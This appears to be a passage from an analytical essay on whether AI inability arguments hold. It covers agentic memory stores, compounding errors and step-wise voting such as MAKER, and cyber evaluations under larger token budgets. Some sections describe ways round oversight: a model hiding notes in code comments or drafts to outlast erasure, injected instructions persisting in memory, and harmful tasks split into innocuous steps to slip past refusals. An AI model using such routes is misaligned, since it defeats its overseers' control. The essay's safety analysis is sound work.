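Writing notes takes skill too. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that maintained their own notes. With one fairly elaborate memory system, GPT-4o-mini broke the required format in 18% of its memory operations, and the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B did so in 30%. A model can hold a fluent conversation while its notes become corrupted, so the damage may not show until much later. Both models are old and small by late 2026 standards, and current models should make fewer such errors.

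### Whether notes can replace learning

A recursive model gets the whole input at the start of one task. Work that lasts months also requires carrying lessons from one session to the next, so many AI agents (models that take actions with tools) write notes to a file or database and read them back later.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a similar arrangement in *The Extended Mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in it. Inga, whose memory is healthy, simply recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it is always at hand and he trusts it without question. Otto can use the notebook to find the museum whether or not it counts as part of his memory.

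Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept that notes are useful but deny that a model with notes has learned anything. Its weights are the same in every session, so it loses the new ability whenever the notes are missing. They compare this to the difference between a lesson written in a diary and one a person has absorbed. They also argue that there can be a limit to how much notes help when a task combines familiar ideas in new ways, and support this with a theorem.

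Take k drugs and a rule that gives the interaction between any two of them. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that a model's notes contain the right answer for n of these pairs, and that it gets at most a fraction a of the other pairs right by reasoning from the notes. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.

To reach a target accuracy t that is higher than a, the notes must therefore cover at least

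n = N × (t − a)/(1 − a)

pairs. With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90%, it needs notes on 3,960 of them. With 1,000 drugs it needs 399,600. A learner that can absorb the rule itself needs a number of examples that depends on the complexity of the rule and the target accuracy, and adding more drugs doesn't by itself increase that number.

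The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the value of *a*. If the model can work out the rule from its notes and apply it to new pairs well enough to reach the target, the theorem sets no minimum on the notes, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A revised version of their paper corrects an argument that was meant to guarantee a ceiling for rules with some structure. They now say that researchers must measure *a* unless the possible rules differ enough from one another.

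The comparison also favors the learner, because the theorem assumes that the rule belongs to a family the learner can represent and that the learner's training method finds a rule that fits. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model may not find such a rule, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it would.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how a model can use notes to get past the ceiling. The rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant and take the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If the prime is 101, and 5 and 6 give 47, the constant is 17. A learner that knows the form of the rule needs only this one example. They assume that a model with fixed weights would do badly because language models are poor at such arithmetic. But a model that can run code, as a recursive model can, could find the constant by subtraction, write "add 17" in its notes and answer every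 later pair correctly. The ceiling is a more serious problem for skills that are hard to write down, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a faint tumour.

A stronger claim is that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Suppose a model has a million-token window and reserves 600,000 tokens for its current task. If it adds 2,000 tokens of essential notes a day, the remaining space lasts 200 days. It can keep the details in files and open them as needed. Before the space runs out, the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. People have to store what they learn in long-term memory because their working memory holds only a handful of items, but a model whose window can hold several novels has less need to do so.

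I find this argument fairly convincing for information about a particular job, such as where a company keeps its records or which methods have already failed.

The argument is weaker for general ability, which would improve only when the developer trained a new model. It also depends on a model being able to identify which details a later session will need.

### Tests of notes against weight updates

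Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested context and weight updates under the same conditions. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four settings, 109 in all. In one setting it fixed faults in a single software library, and in another it repaired queries to a single database. They scored the model's first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

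With no way to carry experience forward, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. The better of two methods for updating its weights raised this to 37.0%. Putting records of its earlier attempts in the context raised it to 49.4%, and the best combination of the two reached 51.6%. On average, the store helped much more than weight updates, and combining them added only a little.

The context held full records of past attempts, so the experiment did not test whether the model could write good notes. In the database setting, the records also led the model to increasingly submit answers without first running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely, restored much of the checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not design their tasks around new combinations of familiar ideas, so their results don't show whether Xu and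 colleagues' ceiling exists in practice.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and finds that those that only change the prompt are insufficient in most of the situations tested. In one experiment, the model had to learn tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that kept rewriting the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. A method that updated the weights while keeping the model's behaviour close to what it had been finished at or above the starting score on all three.

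The two results can be reconciled. The prompt method carried forward a single set of instructions, so the advice on biology could displace the advice on finance. A system that saved each in a separate file could have gone back to the financial advice when needed. The experiment is therefore good evidence against constantly rewriting one prompt, but much weaker evidence against keeping an archive.

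Other work also suggests that rewriting is the weak point. Zahn and Chana, cited in *Learning on the Job* (2026), found that compaction lost 60% of the facts in a model's context. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) argues that repeated rewriting introduces errors into useful memories.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with much stronger models. The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and exploring an unfamiliar database whose layout changes halfway through. It measures how much of the possible improvement each system achieves by remembering earlier problems. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it achieved 15 of the 60 points available.

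The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. An elaborate system that maintained a "playbook" for GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% and cost more than any other. Models often held on to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. These results show that current stores are poor substitutes for ideal learning, but Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, so we can't tell whether retraining would do better.

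A store that keeps the full history also runs out of room first. Each series in the benchmark had only tens of problems, but a project lasting months would eventually force a model to select or summarise. Jiang and colleagues warn that many memory tests fit in a modern context window, so they don't test how well a model does this. How well notes work over a year is still largely unknown.

Weight updates may become easier as well. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that, when its context window fills up, turns the session into question-and-answer pairs and trains a small set of additional weights on them. If such methods become reliable, a safety argument that assumes fixed weights will have to account for both external stores and weight updates as substitutes for memory.

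### Controlling the store

Xu and colleagues point out that people can inspect, filter or delete notes in an external store without changing the model, which is much harder to do with knowledge in the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers could erase the model's files after each session, or have another system read them for signs of a long-running plan.

But forgetting is a real barrier only if the company controls every place where the model can leave text and find it again. The model could use a comment in a program or a draft email as a notebook, or a user could copy the end of one conversation into the next. Someone running an open-weight model can give it access to a disk.

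Stores also let an attack outlast the session in which it happened. A web page may contain hidden instructions that a model mistakes for its user's, and if the model saves them in its notes, it may follow them again weeks later. Xu and colleagues point out that this risk grows with use. If each contact with outside material has a one in a thousand chance of leaving such an instruction in the store, the chance of at least one reaches 63% after 1,000 contacts. This assumes nobody checks or cleans the notes. Regular inspection would lower the risk.

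## A small error rate per step, and a million steps completed by voting

A model's own mistakes become more likely over many steps, just as a poisoned note becomes likely after a thousand contacts. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. An analyst might conclude that a model with a small but persistent error rate is too unreliable to carry out a long plan, such as a months-long intrusion into a company's network.

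### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in the early 2020s. He meant it as an objection to language models in general. They are *autoregressive*, meaning that they write one token at a time and each new token depends on the ones before it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing later can repair them, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

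(1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun gave this formula in his slides for a seminar at New York University, "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. He accepted that better training could make e smaller, but thought the problem would remain as long as models were autoregressive.

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer falls to a half after about 70 tokens if the error rate e is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage. Models are completing longer tasks, but this doesn't refute the formula, since a falling e would produce the same growth.

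Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and errors can't be corrected. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Dropping it raises the predicted success rate somewhat. For example, if half of a model's runs have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, 57% of runs complete 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if every run had the average rate of 1%.

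Dropping the assumption that errors can't be corrected helps much more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 25% chance at each step of getting back. After a thousand steps or a million, it has about a 96% chance of being on track. Under LeCun's assumptions, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be about 0.004%.

One objection raised in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum discussion, is that a model that reasons step by step can write down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun answered that a model trained only to imitate human text has seen few examples of recovery from its own kind of mistake. In a chess game quoted in the discussion, GPT-4 played sensible moves for more than 20 turns, then lost track of the pieces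 and suggested three illegal moves. The defender's worry was reasonable for models trained only by imitation, but developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at tasks, which include many mistakes.

### How often agents repair their errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recordings of AI agents using websites and office software. In one, an agent searching for a flight typed the airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It detected the mistake one step later and soon reopened the airline's page. The researchers found 1,403 errors in all, and the agents repaired 725 (52%) without help. Half of the repairs on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66% of its desktop errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46%.

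The assumption that errors can't be repaired is therefore wrong for about half of these errors, but the chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps. If agents repair 52% of errors and the rest are permanent, the effective error rate falls by about half, and the length of task they can manage roughly doubles.

Unrepaired errors also seem to matter. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, but only about 20% of those in which at least one error remained. Some of that gap probably arises because errors in easier tasks are easier to repair. Very long runs can also fail permanently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which models managed a simulated vending-machine business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely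 recovered.

To complete tasks of any length, a system therefore needs a way to lower its rate of permanent errors as tasks get longer.

### One move per call

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The machine runs several copies of each operation and passes on the majority result. This works if each part fails rarely enough and the parts fail independently.

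Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, applied the same idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models of 2025 could usually write out a whole solution for five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate dropped to zero.

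MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model must return the next move and the resulting position. The prompt includes none of the earlier reasoning, so a long history can't interfere with the answer.

MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. It discards any reply that runs too long or breaks the required format, because both tend to be signs of confusion. Meyerson and colleagues found that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones.

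Unlike the repeated attempts discussed earlier, voting doesn't need a checker, but it needs a better model. A checker can pick out one success among a hundred failures, whereas a vote works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer.

### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree. This is the worst case, since wrong replies that disagree would split their votes. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k votes ahead, changing every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins the vote with odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

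To complete the task, the right answer has to win at all s steps. The probability is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

When k is 1, this is just pˢ, which is LeCun's formula again.

In trials on random steps of the 20-disk puzzle, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, had an error rate of 0.0022. With that rate, the formula gives the following results for all 1,048,575 moves:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given move goes wrong | Average number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
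|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | 2,307 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 42 billion | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes takes about three times as many model calls as using a single vote, and it raises the chance of completing the million steps without an error from almost zero to almost 100%.

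Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of getting a step right by about 450, so the task can be about 450 times as long for the same overall risk of error. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows as s ln s. A task of ten million steps costs a little more than ten times as much as one of a million.

Weaker models need more votes to reach the same reliability. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, a model that errs 10% of the time needs a lead of 8 votes, which takes about 10 votes per move. A model with a 40% error rate needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per move, and one with a 49% error rate needs about 21,000 votes per move. At 50%, no number of votes is enough if the wrong replies all agree.

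Voting on single moves also matters. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if they matched on all 1,000. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost about six times as much, and with 10,000 moves per call it would cost more than two billion times as much. A majority vote on finished solutions is therefore a much weaker substitute for reliability than a vote at every step.

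### The full run

Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the run would cost about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. They ran it with GPT-4.1 mini and a lead of three votes, and it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi almost instantly, as the paper acknowledges, so the result has no practical use in itself. But it refutes the general claim that a model with a fixed error rate can't complete a very long task without a mistake. The software around the model made the run reliable, even though the model itself was no more reliable at the end than at the beginning.

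One move took 18 votes. If every move had an error rate of 0.22%, even a million moves would almost never include one that needed so many votes, so this move must have been much harder than average. The sample replies show that it was hard because the model misread the prompt, which listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies, the model read some of the lists from top to bottom and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was actually at the bottom of its peg under ten smaller disks.

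Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves to check whether errors coincided. No move went wrong both times. But independent errors at a rate of 0.22% would produce only 0.05 such moves on average, so the test could have missed coincidences many times more frequent than chance. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding the long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of these double errors.

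Voting also couldn't help one small model, because it got every sampled move wrong. Requiring a larger lead before accepting an answer makes no difference if the correct answer never receives a vote.

### When the same wrong answer keeps coming back

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping along a line of squares. With n pieces of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and their longest puzzle took only a few hundred. They supplied the strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues had, and required a lead of three votes.

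These are the results for GPT-5.2, as percentages of runs that solved the puzzle:

| Moves in the puzzle | One reply per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Length doesn't explain the failures in the voting column, because voting failed every time at 255 moves and succeeded almost every time at 288. On most moves, the model was nearly always right, but some puzzles included a few moves that it got wrong more than half the time. Usually it had miscounted a long block of identical pieces when writing out the new position, and it tended to make the same miscount each time.

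More votes make this worse. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a particular move 60% of the time. Under MAKER's voting rule, the right answer wins 23% of the time if the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it is ten. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also identifies correlated errors as a reason majority voting can fail, and proposes comparing the evidence at the point where answers diverge instead of counting votes.

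Taking more random samples doesn't fix the problem either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that five voting agents can reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, assuming their errors are independent because each agent uses a different random seed. The seeds do make the replies to a given question independent draws, but if the model usually gets that question wrong, most of the draws will be wrong.

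The average error rate can therefore mislead in an inability argument. Suppose GPT-4.1 mini had always failed on the same 2,307 moves and got every other move right. Its average error rate would still have been 0.22%, but voting would have failed every time. To learn whether voting could make a model reliable, an evaluator should find the hardest steps, sample each one many times, and check whether the most common answer is wrong.

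Even then, a step where voting fails may not be a permanent barrier. Pushkin and Abbé got past most of these steps by looking ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before. The system discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then pools the votes for the next move. This can help because a move that is hard to predict first can be easier partway through a sequence. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 255-move puzzle right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

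Lookahead used about five times as many tokens as ordinary voting on most of these puzzles, and 21 times as many on the longest. Other remedies may use fewer tokens. The hard moves were largely different for different models, so a vote among several models should have fewer shared errors. Pushkin and Abbé also banned tools, and a model that could run a program wouldn't need to count the pieces itself.

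### Who divides the task into steps

In both puzzles, people supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues told the model to alternate between moving the smallest disk clockwise and making the only legal move that didn't involve that disk, so each call had very little to work out. They deliberately tested *execution*, or following a plan correctly, and left *insight*, which includes coming up with the plan, for later work.

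In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply large numbers without being told how to split the problem into steps. Agents proposed several ways to divide each problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and each part was then split again. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This shows that a system can use voting to choose the steps as well as to carry them out. But multiplication is a fairly easy case, because it has a well-known method and a single right answer.

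Research or negotiation would be much harder to complete by voting. Two good plans for an experiment may share hardly a sentence, so a program looking for identical answers would never find a winner. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though that model could also make mistakes. The most popular plan may also be a bad one, and its faults may become visible only much later.

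*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a general theory in which agents check one another's work, but excludes open debate between models from its basic results. Messages in a debate can be persuasive but wrong, so an agent may pass on an error it should have stopped.

### Tests on ordinary work

Voting at every step should work best on long, repetitive jobs that follow a fixed procedure, where each step has one right answer and a program can compare the replies. One example is copying figures from a million paper forms into a database. Published tests of this kind of voting still mostly use puzzles and arithmetic, though some 2026 studies tested dividing more ordinary tasks into steps.

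*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the closest case, a financial calculation. Experts designed a system in which separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, and ordinary software coordinated them. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it produced several complete answers and the most common one was used. With the experts' division of the task, it scored 96.5, at a total cost of $555 instead of $478. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1 to 36.1, and the older GPT-4o from 22.1 to only 22.6.

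GPT-4o probably failed because even the simpler task was too hard for it, as it was for the small model on the Towers of Hanoi. Dividing a task can also fail to help when the task is short. Tran and Kiela, cited in the same paper, found that a single agent did at least as well as a team on questions that combine a few facts, when both used the same number of tokens.

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that operates Android phone apps. On a set of 90 tasks, the success rate fell by 26 percentage points when the researchers gave the whole job to one agent instead of dividing it. Removing any other single part of the system made no significant difference.

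The same study gives some evidence that errors coincide in ordinary work. The system tried 116 tasks twice each and failed about 17% of its attempts. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, it would have failed about three tasks both times, but it failed 11. The failures tended to recur on the same tasks, as they had on the same moves in Checkers Jumping. Voting would therefore probably help less with phone apps than the Towers of Hanoi result suggests, although a count of whole tasks can't show which steps caused the failures.

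Ordinary work is also easier than the puzzles in one respect, because it seldom requires every step to be right. The same is true of many harmful tasks. A fraudster who sends a million personalised messages can still succeed if thousands of them go wrong. LeCun's formula gives the chance of a perfect run, so it is of little use for predicting an outcome that needs only some of the steps to succeed. It is more relevant to an intrusion in which a single mistake would alert the defenders. Voting could make such a mistake less likely by improving the choice of each command, but it couldn't undo a bad command after the system had carried it out.

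### Small steps and oversight

Meyerson and colleagues think that dividing work into tiny steps would make AI safer. Each call would have a narrow purpose that people could audit, and small models could do most of the work, so developers would have less need for powerful ones.

This is plausible when the person who sets up the system wants it to be safe. The narrow view could instead make misuse easier, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still carry out one small step that looks harmless on its own. An argument that small models are safe because they are unreliable would also fail for any dangerous task that someone could divide in this way.

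A company that runs a model on its own servers might notice three million nearly identical calls and investigate them. But gpt-oss-20B, which had the lowest projected cost in Meyerson and colleagues' comparison, is an open-weight model, so its developer couldn't see calls made on someone else's computers.

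## Cyber tests with larger budgets and repeated attempts

Voting can make a model reliable at small steps, but someone has to divide the work into those steps. Letting a model work longer on the whole task, or try it again, is simpler, and either can undermine an inability argument based on a low test score. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking exercises within a test's limits, and its developer concludes that it is too weak to help an attacker much. An attacker could let the model work longer or make more attempts than the test allowed.

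Most tests of AI agents limit the tokens a model may use, the actions it may take or the money it may spend. These limits keep the tests affordable and make models easier to compare. They restrict *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. A user can put this compute into one long attempt, in which the model explores, checks its work and repairs mistakes, or into many shorter, separate attempts. A long attempt suits tasks in which each discovery leads to the next, while fresh attempts help when a model tends to settle on a wrong idea early and stick with it.

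### Raising the limit on hacking exercises

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised the budget limits for some of their private hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget seldom changed results before November 2025, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so that a run could continue after the context window filled. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

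The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If that trend continued, which is not guaranteed, reaching 60% would take a budget of about 2.4 billion tokens, because each additional point requires more compute than the last.

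An attacker may still be able to afford that rate. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, 2.4 billion tokens would cost very roughly $500 to $3,000. That would be expensive for an evaluator who has to cover dozens of tasks with several attempts at each, but it might not be for a criminal group with one valuable target.

### How long a task the models can manage

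Evaluators often summarise such results as a *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, if they are similar to those in the test. To estimate this, evaluators time people on each task, fit a curve relating the model's success rate to those times, and find where it crosses 80%. The figure is not how long the model can work on its own, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, the research non-profit that developed the measure.

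The horizon depends heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% horizon of the most advanced models on hacking exercises from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A fixed limit mostly cuts off long tasks because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. AISI found this on its own tasks and on METR's software tasks, even when it counted only the cheapest successful run for each task. By its rough figures, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. (Those round numbers climb faster than human time does, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.)

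Measured progress is also faster with a larger token budget, because newer models gain more from it. For models released over the previous year, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. A developer who tests every new model with the smaller budget could therefore overestimate how long an inability argument will last.

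AISI knows that the smaller token limit understates what models can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier AISI post, says that AISI kept the limit so that results stay comparable over time, and because models given more tokens succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but it makes the scores poor evidence that models can't do a task.

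The same post gives reasons to treat the 14-hour figure with caution. The longest task in the set at the time took 12 hours, so 14 hours is probably an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time even with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about two hours at that limit. A single horizon figure doesn't show that a model can fail at some short tasks and solve some very long ones.

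### Simulated networks

Hacking exercises test separate skills, but AISI also has two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Mythos version also completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An evaluator who used the 2.5-million-token limit would have seen none of the successes on "The Last Ones".

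Both ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. On a defended network, a longer run or another attempt would give defenders more chances to notice the attack. Compute is a weaker substitute for skill on such a network than on these ranges, but we can't tell from AISI's results how much weaker.

Extra compute does not help every model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers and their co-authors, compared budgets across seven sets of tests, including the cyber range "The Last Ones". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested on that range, stopped making progress well before it used up its budget, apparently because it lacked the skill to get further.

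### What another attempt is worth

As in the earlier example of a system that succeeds 20% of the time, n independent attempts with a chance p each give at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 60 give 95%. A model that looks weak on a single attempt could be dangerous when used by someone who can make 60 attempts.

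But test results are usually averages over many tasks, and putting an average into this formula can be badly misleading. A model with a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half also averages 5%.

| Attempts at each task | Solved if every task has a 5% chance | Solved if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% |
| 60 | 95% | 49.9% |
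| 1,000 | practically 100% | just under 50% |

The second model never solves more than 50% of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. Smaller differences in difficulty between tasks have a smaller effect in the same direction. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go increasingly to tasks the model is unlikely to solve. The formula therefore always overestimates the share of tasks solved, unless every task is equally hard.

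The effect is large in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave several models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. If each attempt had had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, the model would have solved about 86%. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none in 10,000 attempts.

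Repeated attempts still helped some models considerably. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it repaired 56%, more than the 43% that the best system of the time repaired with one. A test that allowed only one attempt would have underestimated what DeepSeek-Coder-V2 could do with more.

METR found a similar mixture in newer results. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was probably near 50%. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, six attempts per task would solve 98% of them. With the mixture METR found, six attempts would solve only about two thirds.

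A model that failed every attempt at a task may still be able to succeed at it. METR normally runs a model six times on each task, and a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six attempts more than half the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Ordinary tests can therefore hardly distinguish a small chance from no chance, a difference that matters greatly when an attacker can try thousands of times.

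The 50% ceiling in the table is also less reassuring if the attacker can choose the task. If a harmful outcome requires only one success on any task, the tasks on which the model has a 10% chance matter most, and the average over all tasks is nearly irrelevant. More attempts don't help if the outcome requires a particular task that the model can't do.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

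All these figures apply only if someone can recognise a success. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, but a user benefits from that only with a good checker. Software can check programs and formal proofs, but it couldn't check mathematics problems written in words. On those problems, as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share for which Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues had to choose one answer to submit, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, because neither method could reliably pick out the right answers.

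A checker that makes mistakes can also limit how much repeated attempts help. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, it accepts about 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones. If the user keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right about 72% of the time. On a harder task, where the model is right only 0.5% of the time, this falls to 20%. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept an answer, but they don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right.

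In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write short programs until one passed a small set of tests, then ran the successful programs through a much longer set. Weaker models' programs failed the longer set more often. Some models could not have matched the first attempt of GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, even with unlimited retries. When the researchers subtracted points for faulty programs that had passed the small set, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model with a large penalty for errors.

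Their result corrects Brown and colleagues' optimism about weak models, but most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A proof checker, which doesn't accept wrong proofs, would remove the ceiling. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) is more optimistic. Using 21 models and 16 sets of tests, it argues that scores from one run of one model miss much of what users could get by repeating attempts or choosing among models. It leaves checker errors for later work, so its estimates are closer to what is possible with a perfect checker.

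Repeated attempts work unusually well in hacking because success is so easy to check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model either finds the hidden string or it doesn't. A real attacker can also usually tell whether an intrusion worked, and loses little from an occasional mistake about this. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling should therefore matter less for an attacker than for a company that plans to use the code a model writes.

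McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker adds during a single attempt. They let six models submit up to 999 answers to each task and told them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on software repairs, at 16.0 points against 12.7, perhaps because a model can get much of the feedback it needs by running the code. The figures without feedback are somewhat inflated because they count a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it.

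### One long attempt or ten short ones

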